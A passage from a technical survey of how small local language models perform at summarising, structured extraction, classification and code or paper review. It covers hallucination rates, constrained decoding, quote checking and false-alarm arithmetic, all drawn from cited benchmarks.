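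The effect on a published rate is simple to work out. If h is the true share of hallucinated summaries, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

On Vectara's old set, f must have been very small, since HHEM flagged under 3% of some models' summaries. If f was near zero and s was 0.32, a measured rate of 3% would mean a true rate of about 9%. This is only an illustration, because the value of s comes from different summaries, but it is fairly clear that the measured rates were too low.

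FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built to replace HHEM, uses a much stronger model (o3-mini at high effort) as the judge. The judge's prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, with people's notes on which phrases were unsupported and why. On FaithBench, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy, compared with 69% for the best detector that judged the whole summary without such notes. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones.

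The rates that Tamber and colleagues report with it are several times higher than those on Vectara's old set:

| Model | HHEM, old Vectara set | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |

The detector accounts for only part of the gap, because FaithJudge's material also includes the difficult FaithBench articles, question answering, and overviews written from structured data. Still, the two estimates for Mistral Small, the only model in the table that fits on a personal computer, are an error in one summary in thirty and an error in one in six, which would lead to very different decisions about checking. FaithJudge also tends to miss real errors more often than it flags false ones. *Rethinking Evaluation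 for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on longer texts and found that they still fell well short of the best possible score, and that a plain request to a language model did about as well as the specialised methods.

### Model size and model generation

Huang and colleagues had four open models summarise news stories and chats, and had GPT-4o mark every phrase that the source didn't support. Llama 3.2 1B wrote unfaithful summaries for 64% of the CNN and Daily Mail stories, 70% of the BBC stories and 83% of the chats, compared with 17%, 25% and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 1B model's unfaithful summaries also contained more hallucinated text. For the chats, 43% of the tokens in these summaries were hallucinated, compared with 23% for the 8B model.

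Vectara's old set came mainly from the same CNN and Daily Mail collection, which allows a rough comparison. HHEM gave the two Llama models error rates of 20.7% and 5.4%. GPT-4o, judging summaries of similar stories, gave both models rates about three times as high. Neither set of labels came from people, and the prompts differed, but both detectors found a similar ratio between the models despite very different error rates.

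Those Llama models date from 2024, and the smallest models have improved a great deal since. The August 2025 figures from Vectara include two generations of Qwen at nearly matching sizes:

| Size | Qwen2.5 (2024) | Qwen3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B / 0.6B | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| 1.5B / 1.7B | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| 3B / 4B | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| 7B / 8B | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 14B | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 32B | 3.0% | 2.8% |

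Size mattered a lot in the older generation of models up to about 7B and hardly at all beyond that, but it makes little difference in the newer generation. With 831 documents, a rate of 3% has a margin of about ±1.2 points, so most of the Qwen3 models are effectively tied. Gemma 3 shows a mild version of the old pattern, with its rate falling from 5.3% at 1B to 2.8% at 12B. The choice of model can matter more than its size, since at 9B GLM-4 had a rate of 1.3% and Gemma 2 had 10.1%.

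I would be wary of concluding that a 0.6B model now summarises as well as a 32B one.

The articles were half a page long, and a model can keep its rate low by copying sentences instead of condensing them. Other tests are needed to show whether the summaries are useful.

### Omissions, long documents and training

A faithfulness score doesn't measure what a summary leaves out, so a single correct sentence about a forty-page report would score perfectly. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) measured faithfulness and completeness separately, using a language model to grade completeness on what appears to be a five-point scale. They also tried to reduce faithfulness errors through direct preference optimisation. For each good summary, they made a bad version by replacing names and figures with false ones and rewriting one or more sentences to add unsupported material. They then trained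 the model to prefer the good version.

| Qwen2.5 size | Faithfulness (0 to 1), before → after | Completeness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 → 0.77 | 2.57 → 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 3.22 → 3.20 |
| 3B | 0.91 → 0.93 | 3.30 → 3.43 |
| 7B | 0.95 → 0.96 | 3.30 → 3.80 |

Before training, the 7B model was more faithful than the 3B model but no more complete. Training improved faithfulness most in the smallest models, which had the most to fix, but the trained 0.5B model was still less faithful than the untrained 1.5B one. At 7B the gain was almost all in completeness, and ordinary training on good summaries alone achieved practically the same result (3.79). So it is usually cheaper to use a better model than to train a tiny one. Training on subtle errors also worked better than training on crude ones. When the flawed summaries paired with the good ones included heavily rewritten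 versions, the 0.5B model's faithfulness fell from 0.77 to 0.74, probably because the model learned to recognise a difference in style.

Huang and colleagues trained on the marked phrases themselves. Their most effective method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each hallucinated token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is large when p is close to 1 and almost zero when p is small. It doesn't apply to the rest of the sentence.

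Summarising a long document in stages adds errors at each stage. Suppose a model splits a 60,000-word report into 20 parts, summarises each in 150 words, and merges those summaries into one of 300 words. If 5% of the part-summaries contain one unsupported statement, the 20 of them contain one on average. The final summary keeps about a tenth of the material, so on average 0.1 of an error survives, and merging adds another 0.05. The total of 0.15 errors per final summary is three times the rate for a single pass. At FaithJudge's 17% rate, the total is 0.51, or about one error for every two summaries. Both totals assume that merging is no harder than summarising an article, but drift suggests that it is harder.

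Omissions build up in the same way. If each stage keeps a given key point 90% of the time, two stages keep it 81% of the time. Points that look minor within their own chapter, such as an exception on page 50 to a rule on page 3, are most at risk. One pass is therefore better when a document fits comfortably in the context window, even though the hallucination rates Vectara measured rise with document length.

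### How far to trust the result

A model of 4B or more from 2025 or later can summarise a news story, an email thread or a report of up to about a thousand words well enough for a reader to see what the text is about and decide whether to read it. HHEM flags 2% to 4% of such summaries, and a stricter check would probably find errors in about 10%. Summaries of chats, and probably of meeting transcripts, deserve more caution. Both Llama models wrote unfaithful summaries more often for chats than for news stories.

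From there to about 20,000 words, an 8B to 14B model is a sensible minimum, and a 27B model is better if the machine has room for it. The 4% to 5% in the March 2026 figures is the best available estimate for this range, though a lenient one. Those figures predate Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, which may well do better. Any number, date or name needs checking against the source passage before the reader repeats it to someone else.

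Beyond that length, or whenever the model processed the document in pieces, the summary is best used for deciding which chapters to read. The same is true of summaries from any model under about 2B parameters, which may miss the main point even when everything in them is true.

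## Extracting fields and sorting items into categories

Extraction is stricter than summarising because it must return the same few facts from every document, such as the end date and yearly price of each of a thousand contracts, in a form that a spreadsheet or database accepts. Classification is stricter still because each answer must be one label from a fixed list. Small models of about 14B parameters and above do both well when the document states the answer outright, but much worse when the answer takes interpretation.

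### Setting up the job

Each field needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. For an invoice, "the date by which the customer must pay" is a better definition than "date", because an invoice may carry an issue date, a delivery date and a payment date. The definition also needs a rule for when the value is absent. If an invoice gives only "payment within 30 days", the rule should state whether to work out the date or leave the field empty. A field for the penalty for leaving a contract early should allow both "none", for contracts that rule out a penalty, and an empty value (null), for contracts that never mention one.

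The definitions then go into a schema, a description of the output that a program can read. Most schemas describe JSON, a text format for labelled data. This one covers a single field of an invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "due_date_quote": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "due_date": { "type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["due_date_quote", "due_date"],
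  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Both entries must be present, though either can be null. The quote is the passage that contains the value, copied word for word. It comes first so that the passage is already in the model's context when it writes the value. The other fields follow the same pattern.

### How constrained decoding works

A small model that has to produce JSON will sometimes leave out a bracket, add a friendly sentence or put a price in quotation marks. Constrained decoding makes such errors impossible:

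1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may come next at any point.
2. Each time the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, the software compares every token with the grammar and the text so far. It sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero, which is called masking.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token from them.

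Suppose an invoice is in Swiss francs but the schema allows only EUR, GBP and USD. If each code is one token, the model might give CHF a probability of 0.90, EUR 0.06, USD 0.03 and GBP 0.01. Masking removes CHF and rescales the others to 0.60 for EUR, 0.30 for USD and 0.10 for GBP. The most likely output is then EUR, which fits the schema but is wrong. Adding "other" to the list lets the model avoid choosing a wrong currency.

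The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists Outlines, XGrammar and llama.cpp among the programs that can force a model's output to follow a schema. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex one.

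### What the constraint does to accuracy

Chavan tested five models of 0.6B to 4B on 14 tasks, including a receipt, a business card and a log file. Without a grammar constraining their output, the two Llama models matched the schema on only 11 of the 14 tasks. With the grammar, all five models matched it every time. The values also became more accurate, and Llama 3.2 1B went from 77% to 99% correct. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", and the grammar made them write the correct numbers instead.

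The constraint did not add missing content. One task needed a web search and an email, and Qwen3 0.6B produced only the search, with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B produced both and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a case where enforcing a schema made the output much less accurate. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every entry fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the schema, every entry still fitted but only 48% were correct. Nearly all the new errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes, and a calendar would have accepted the entry.

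The two results probably differ because of how good the output was to begin with. Chavan's models often got the form wrong, so the constraint could correct it. Ray's model already got the form right on every calendar request, so the constraint could only make its results worse. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) shows the same pattern. With constraints, one weak model rose from 0% to 75%, while Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35% on its first attempt. But models of similar size can also react very differently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) held the task and schema fixed and found that enforcing the grammar lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.2 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered scores little or not at all.

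It is safest to run about 50 documents with and without the constraint and compare the extracted values, not the share of valid files. If the constraint makes the values worse, a program can ask for JSON in the prompt, check each result against the schema, and retry the few that fail. Another option is to let the model write freely, then convert its answer to JSON. In Ray's smaller follow-up with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, against 26.8% when the grammar applied from the start.

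### Checking the quotes

A schema can't be used to check whether a value came from the document, but a script can search the source for the quote given with each value, as it does for the supporting passages in a summary. The script should then convert dates and numbers to the same format and check that the value appears in the quote. This second check would have caught the 180-minute meeting, because the only number in the request was 30.

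*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) is the largest published use of the first test, covering traits such as adult size and toxicity for about 410,000 species. The model left the field empty for 37% of the 10.8 million possible values. Another 9.5%, or about 15% of the non-empty answers, failed because the quote wasn't in the source, and only 0.09% failed because the value was outside the allowed list. The model ran on Xiaomi's servers, and small local models may well do worse. A later audit found only 90% of the quotes in the stored records word for word in the source, so the check is worth repeating on the finished table.

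Some of those failures are harmless copying slips, which a looser comparison accepts. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) scored how similar each quote from Gemini 2.5 Pro was to the text of the PDF. The check flagged 7.7% of quotes when it required at least 80% similarity, and 6.1% when it required at least 70%. Loose matching is risky for numbers, because "12.5 mg" and "125 mg" are about 92% similar, so the script should require digits to match exactly.

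A quote can match the source word for word and still not support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical answers and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to quote word for word, while Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but left out context that the claim needed. A quote can also omit a word that reverses its meaning. An exact search would accept "evidence of metastasis" as a quote from "no evidence of metastasis". If the script displays the whole sentence around each quote, a reviewer can see the "no".

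| Error | Example from an invoice | Does the quote check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | An order number that appears nowhere | Yes |
| Miscopied value | 1,404 when the quote has 1,440 | Only if the script compares the value with the quote |
| Real value in the wrong field | The issue date entered as the due date | No |
| Missed value | The due date left empty although the invoice gives one | No, because there is no quote to check |
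| Lost negation | "Late fee applies" copied from "no late fee applies" | No |

### A thousand documents with five fields each

Suppose a model extracts 5 fields from each of 1,000 documents and gets 97% of the 5,000 values right, leaving 150 wrong. If errors are independent, a document has a 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859 chance of having no errors, so about 141 documents have at least one. Real errors cluster, because a bad scan or an unusual layout can spoil every field in a document. If all 5 fields were wrong in every affected document, the 150 errors would affect only 30 documents.

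Suppose the 150 errors are evenly split between invented values, real values in the wrong field and missed values. The quote check catches the 50 invented values. The other 100 errors remain, so accuracy is 98% and about 96 documents still contain an error. The check also flags correct values when the model has reworded their quotes. At the 15% rate from Wang's project, it would flag about 750 values, including those 50. Asking the model again for only the flagged fields takes little compute and leaves fewer values for a person to check.

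Other simple rules can catch some of the remaining errors. Checking that the due date isn't earlier than the issue date, and that the net amount plus tax equals the total, can expose values in the wrong field. To find missed values, a script can list every document where the due date is empty but the text contains "due" or "payable".

### Accuracy on documents that experts have labelled

Most of the careful measurements come from hospitals, which have many free-text reports and can't send them to outside companies. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) tested Phi-4 (14B), quantised to 4 bits, on reports from 100 colonoscopies, covering 215 tissue samples. Clinicians had labelled every field. The model got the type of sample right 99.5% of the time, the location and the diagnosis 98.1%, whether the surgeon had removed all of the growth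 94.9%, and the size given in the colonoscopy report 93.5%.

These figures count an empty field as correct when the report has nothing to extract, so they can hide errors. For polyps that the doctor saw but didn't remove, accuracy was 90.3%, yet 29% of the details the model extracted about them were wrong.

A program, rather than the model, decided when each patient should return by applying the British guidelines to the extracted fields. Its advice was right for 96 of 100 patients at the first hospital trust and 93 of 100 at the second. Someone can read the program's rules and update them when the guidelines change, without changing the model.

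*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) compared five local models with human coders on 300 German radiology reports. One task was to mark which of several sites the report said the cancer had spread to. The other was to classify whether the cancer was responding to treatment, which reports often don't state directly.

| | Sites of spread | Response to treatment | Time per report |
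|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 98.4% | 86.0% | 120 s |
| gpt-oss 120B | 97.6% | 78.3% | 45 s |
| QwQ 32B | 97.4% | 73.7% | 47 s |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.0% | 72.0% | 63 s |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95.8% | 65.9% | 11 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 69.3% | 33 s |

The models ran on data-centre graphics cards, so a laptop would be much slower. On the first task, the 32B models came within 1.5 points of the humans, but on the second they were at least 12 points behind. Two senior oncologists reviewed the 128 cases where gpt-oss disagreed with the human labels and changed 30 of those labels. All the models except gpt-oss improved when they could reason in ordinary text before filling in the JSON, which fits Ray's advice.

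*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of model sizes, covering 15 models on about 4,000 reports in Dutch, English and Czech. On a scale from 0 to 1, models above 150B parameters scored 0.78, those of 8B to 27B scored 0.77, and those of 1.5B to 4B scored 0.57. Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) ranked first overall. The score averages different measures for different kinds of field, so 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the values were right. The scores also use the best prompt for each model, which raises every model's score. Where several people had labelled the same reports, the best model agreed with the final labels about as well as the people agreed with one another.

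Comparisons with hosted models give mixed results. In *Who labels best?*, a study of scan reports on blood clots in the lung, the best open-weight models had an F1 of 0.98, the same as GPT-4 variants. F1 combines precision (the share of reported values that are right) and recall (the share of true values that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In contrast, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of work on breast cancer, cites a test in which GPT-4o was 96.1% accurate and Llama 3.1 8B only 75.0%. However, that 8B model dates from 2024, and the task was different. A current model of 24B or more is probably only slightly less accurate than a hosted model at extracting facts that the text states plainly.

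In the lung study, a set of hand-written rules had an F1 of only 0.81. When the researchers used a language model for just the fields where the rules had failed, accuracy reached 99.8%. This combination took 1 hour, compared with 8.1 hours for the open-weight models alone.

### The hard cases

**Inference across sentences.** Many fields require combining facts from different places in the text. In Passweg's study, humans recognised 96.7% of cases of cancer progression, and the models recognised 70% to 77%. In Spaanderman's, the best model scored 0.65 on counting small strokes in one part of the brain, compared with 0.83 between human raters. Extracting the stated facts separately, such as a tumour's current and previous size, and comparing them with a program often helps.

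Converting a PDF to text can run a table's columns together, separating numbers from their headings. If the software misreads an 8 as a 3 in a scan, the quote check will pass the 3 because it searches the misread text. Some small models, such as Muse Glimmer, can read an image of the page directly, but then the script has no text to search. A person has to check important numbers against the original page.

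Medical reports often state what wasn't found, as in "no adenocarcinoma". Zecevic and colleagues had a separate field for negated findings, and Phi-4 filled it in correctly 99.1% of the time. A field with the options "confirmed", "ruled out" and "not mentioned" is safer than a yes-or-no field.

**Rare categories.** Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds something rare. Suppose 10 reports in 1,000 mention a certain complication, and a model finds 9 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, about 20 reports. Its accuracy is 97.9%, but only 9 of its 29 flags are right, and its F1 is 0.46. Accuracy was also a poor measure on the cancer-spread task, where only 193 of the 2,634 answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 92.7%. More than a third of the sites Llama 3.3 70B marked as affected were false alarms.

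### Sorting items into categories

Classification needs the same preparation as extraction, with a list of labels in place of the fields. Circo (2026), in *Structured Data Extraction with Local Models*, gives complete code for assigning complaints from New York residents to one of nine city agencies. A 4B Qwen model ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, took 10 to 20 seconds per complaint, and chose the right agency for 9 out of 10. Ten complaints are too few to measure accuracy, but the example shows how little set-up the job takes. The server only ensures that the output is valid JSON. A later step drops any complaint whose assigned agency isn't on the list, so anyone adapting the code should save those complaints to a separate file.

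Results are much better when the labels mean what they appear to mean. Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *From Online User Feedback to Requirements*, sorted app reviews with five models of 3.8B to 9B parameters from 2023 and 2024. The best F1 was 0.74 for telling bug reports from feature requests and other comments, but 0.55 for deciding which quality of the software a review was about, such as usability or reliability. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the average from 0.59 to 0.68 on the first task, but only from 0.47 to 0.49 on the second. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly found that models given only a prompt matched trained classifiers at recognising positive and negative opinions, but most fell behind on genres and topics, where written guidelines define the labels.

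*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on 46 datasets from published papers. With only a prompt, Jev matched the published method on 12 of them. It did so on 5 of the 6 datasets with two labels, but on none of the 5 with more than 300. In 18 of the 34 datasets where it fell short, the main cause was a rule that the annotators followed but that wasn't in the label. For example, in one collection of hateful posts, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that praised hate groups. They gave the label to 150 posts, while Jev gave it to 85. Clef, an open-weight 27B model built for the same job, had the same overall outcome as Jev on 39 of the 45 datasets it was tested on.

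A model's probabilities help to decide which items need a person. On three of six sets where Jev fell short of the published accuracy, it reached that accuracy by answering only when it was confident, which still covered 41% to 87% of the items. On the other three, no confidence threshold was high enough. A program can read the same probabilities from an ordinary local model, and Qwen3.8-27B used this way scored only 1.7 points below Clef.

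### Training on a few hundred examples

When instructions and examples in the prompt aren't enough, the next step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled items. The usual method for a small language model is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust their effect. QLoRA does the same with a quantised model, which takes less memory. The main alternative is an encoder such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, a much smaller model that reads a text and returns a label but can't write.

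Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much of the gap between Jev's prompt-only score and the published method's score each approach closed with 500 training examples. The median was 97% for LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B and 59% for the encoders. The tuned Qwen model matched the published method on 6 of 13 tasks, and the encoders did so on 3. The separate validation set had another 376 to 1,000 examples. Training took about an hour on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre card, and needed 56 GiB of memory, far more than a consumer card has. Most people would have to rent the hardware for training, even if they run the finished model at home.

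A 4B model is much easier to train. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained Qwen3.5 4B with QLoRA on 500 labels, which raised its F1 by 3 to 22 points on five datasets. Part of the gain on one dataset came from giving the untrained model an unsuitable prompt. The tests were easier than most real jobs because each question offered 3 to 22 options, always including the right one.

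An encoder needs more labelled examples when there are more categories. On hate speech, with three categories, DeBERTa overtook Jev after 100 to 250 labelled examples. On requests to a digital assistant, with 64 categories, it needed 2,500 to 5,000 to do so. With 150 categories and 100 labelled examples, 50 categories had no example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. The tuned 4B model scored only 2.6 points below Jev, presumably because it could use the categories' names.

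An encoder is often the better choice when there are many labelled examples and few categories. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, trained classifiers beat language models that were 100 to 6,000 times larger but had not been trained for the task. The classifiers are also fast enough to sort large collections on an ordinary computer.

Labelling 500 items at half a minute each takes about four hours. Some of them should be kept out of training to test fairly whether the trained model beats the prompt. If the categories change later, editing a line of the prompt takes less work than relabelling items for the trained model.

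## Reviewing text and code

Reviewing fits the reductive label less neatly than summarising or extraction does. People use the word for at least three jobs, and the evidence supports small models in only one of them:

- **Checking** a text against a source or a list of rules. Does the article support every claim in this summary?
- **Finding defects.** Does this function ever return a wrong result? Does this cited paper exist?
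- **Judging quality.** Is this a good essay? Should the team accept this change to the program?

Checking resembles extraction because the prompt contains everything the reviewer needs. Each finding points to a passage, and a person can confirm or reject it by comparing two pieces of text. To find a defect, the reviewer must work out what the code does when it runs or recall how a library behaves, and one wrong step produces a false alarm or a missed bug. Judging quality requires a standard that the text doesn't contain, and no passage can show that the judgement is wrong.

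Giving a reviewer a rule doesn't always turn finding defects into simple checking. A reviewer can apply "Every function has a comment" just by reading the code. But to apply "The function returns the second-largest number in the list", the reviewer has to work out what the code does with every kind of list, including one where the largest number appears twice.

### Checking summaries and labelling changes

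*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini et al., 2025) tested whether models can spot unsupported statements in Persian summaries. For each of 4,000 articles, three large models each wrote a false summary, and the researchers kept the one GPT-4o rated most plausible. Human annotators confirmed the errors in 3,917 of the chosen summaries. Each tested model then read the article with either the true or the false summary and gave a yes-or-no judgement of the summary.

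| Model | False summaries caught | True summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | about 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | about 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 98% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 99.1% | 34.5% |
| Dorna (8B, tuned for Persian) | 95.3% | 4.2% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's overall score, which averages the shares of true and false summaries that a model judged correctly. Qwen scored 0.53 and caught 99.9% of the false summaries, so it accepted only 2 × 0.53 − 0.999 ≈ 6% of the true ones. It answered "no" almost every time, and a program that always did so would have caught all the false summaries.

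Dorna shows that an 8B model can be good at catching false summaries. But the detection rate of Dorna2, a later Persian version of Llama 3.1 8B, was about 60 percentage points lower than that of Llama itself. The other small models date from 2024 and probably had little Persian in their training data, so current small models should do better in English.

The same study also gave the models true-or-false questions with no article to check against. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.47, where random guessing would score 0.50.

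Even when a model has the source, claims missing from it can be harder to catch than claims it contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) had seven large models compare legal claims with the court decisions they cited. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 9.6% of those that it simply didn't contain. A missing claim has no conflicting passage for the model to find. Asking the model to copy out the supporting passage helps here, as it does with summaries.

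Some questions about code are also mainly reading tasks. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether seven local models could tell if a recorded change to a program fixed a bug. Their F1 scores were about two-thirds higher than that of the usual keyword search, and the largest model wasn't the best.

### Explaining code and finding bugs

Explaining code is closer to summarising than to looking for bugs. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both skills. The models explained functions taken from GitHub and wrote review comments on proposed changes, and GPT-4o graded both. The last column shows how well the models recognised functions with security flaws.

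| Model | Explaining code | Review comments | Spotting security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 30.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 31.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 81.4% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.2% | 30.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 26.9% | 67.3% |

Small models of around 30B explain code about as well as many commercial models of 2025. Even a 3B model may be useful for simple descriptions. In the *Local LLMs thread* on a forum for Haskell programmers, one user reports that Llama 3.2 3B accurately listed the concepts used in a piece of code. The scores for writing review comments are hard to interpret, since all 26 models in the study scored between 27% and 32%. A change can deserve many different comments, so the test may mostly measure whether a model makes the same comment as the human reviewer.

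Finding bugs goes much worse, mainly because of false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions with a description of what each should do. Every function came in a correct and a faulty version, and the models couldn't run the code. The prompt asked for a bare yes or no, for an answer with an explanation, or for an answer, an explanation and a fix. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises:

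| Model | Prompt | Faulty code caught | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes or no | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| | with explanation | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| | with explanation and fix | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | yes or no | 93.3% | 35.9% |
| | with explanation | 85.4% | 31.1% |
| | with explanation and fix | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | yes or no | 97.6% | 26.2% |
| | with explanation | 100% | 58.5% |
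| | with explanation and fix | 100% | 73.2% |

A prompt that asks for a fix seems to push the model to find something to fix. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14%, it invented a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a reader can't dismiss these false rejections at a glance.

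Newer models do better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment on audited versions of the exercises, and six models wrongly rejected an average of 8.8% of the correct HumanEval programs, even when the prompt asked for a fix. Asking for an explanation and a fix still affected the smaller model in a family more, raising false rejections by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 1.9 for Claude Opus. Neither Claude model would run on a laptop, so a current 27B model may well do worse than the 8.8% average.

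These exercises are much easier than real programs. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Mistral correctly identified 43% and 44% of real bugs from Python projects. Many of their other answers flagged a problem but missed the cause or the fix. In *From Discussion to Execution* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.78 when reviewing buggy data science code, but only 0.54 and 0.50 on the repaired versions.

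### Security flaws and pull requests

Reviewing code for security also requires finding the files that contain a flaw. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 software projects. Each model got a general description of one type of weakness, could use up to 15 commands to search the project's files, and had to name the files with the flaw. The model then repeated the search on the repaired version, where the right answer was to name no files.

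| System | F1 for naming the right files | Repaired projects with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.034 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.043 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.091 | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.101 | 32% |
| Semgrep (fixed rules, no model) | 0.086 | 9% |
| Antares 3B (trained for this task) | 0.223 | 97% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 72% |

Semgrep, a free program that searches code for known bad patterns, did twice as well as the 9B model and about as well as the 27B one, with far fewer false reports. Antares almost matched GPT-5.5 on vulnerable projects, but it also reported a flaw in nearly every repaired project, which shows why testing on repaired projects matters. The other small models' scores may be too high, because running out of turns on a repaired project counted as a correct answer.

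*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a tool in which a conventional program finds the flaws and the local model has the easier job of explaining them. The model never decides whether a flaw exists.

Good results on artificial bugs don't carry over to real pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team reviews before accepting. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five hosted models on 100 samples with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fixing pull requests. The best F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall, so size wasn't the main problem. All five models missed nearly every bug that affected only speed. A laptop model is unlikely to do better on real pull requests, even if it scores well on planted bugs.

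### Scientific papers and overall verdicts

Measurements of small models reviewing whole papers are hard to find. The closest evidence covers one part of the job, checking whether the cited works exist. *HALLMARK* (2026) gave models 606 false or altered references and 513 genuine ones, with no way to look them up. Qwen3 models of 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B flagged 97% to 99% of the bad references, but also 94% to 98% of the genuine ones. Their stated confidence was typically 95%, whether they were right or not.

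The models probably failed because they remember so few papers, as the earlier reference test found. Looking up the references turns the task back into checking. A program called bibtex-updater, which compares each reference with publication databases, caught 82% of the bad references and flagged 5% of the genuine ones. The same researchers designed the program and the benchmark together, which may have inflated its results, but the gap is very large.

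A small model can check whether a paper is internally consistent and follows a journal's rules. It can list numbers in the abstract that don't appear in the results, or abbreviations that the paper never defines. To judge whether the finding is new, it would need to compare the paper with others that it hasn't been given.

Asking a small model to mark a paper out of ten, or to decide whether it should be accepted, is riskier still. GPT-4o rejected 26% of a set of correct programs with one wording of the request and 73% of the same programs with another. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models acting as judges were influenced by the order of the candidates and by which text they had written themselves. A small model's mark may depend as much on the prompt as on the paper.

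### How many alarms are real

As with rare categories in extraction, a reviewer's alarms are worth less when faults are uncommon. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 50 are faulty. The reviewer catches 80% of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

- true alarms: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- false alarms: 950 × 0.10 = 95
- share of alarms that are right: 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

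In general, if p is the share of functions that are faulty, s the share of those that the reviewer catches and f the share of sound functions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If half the functions were faulty, as in many benchmarks, 89% of the same reviewer's alarms would be right. In *HALLMARK*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-alarm rate, flagging 5% of genuine references. If 2% of the references in a real paper were false, only 16% of the model's alarms would be right.

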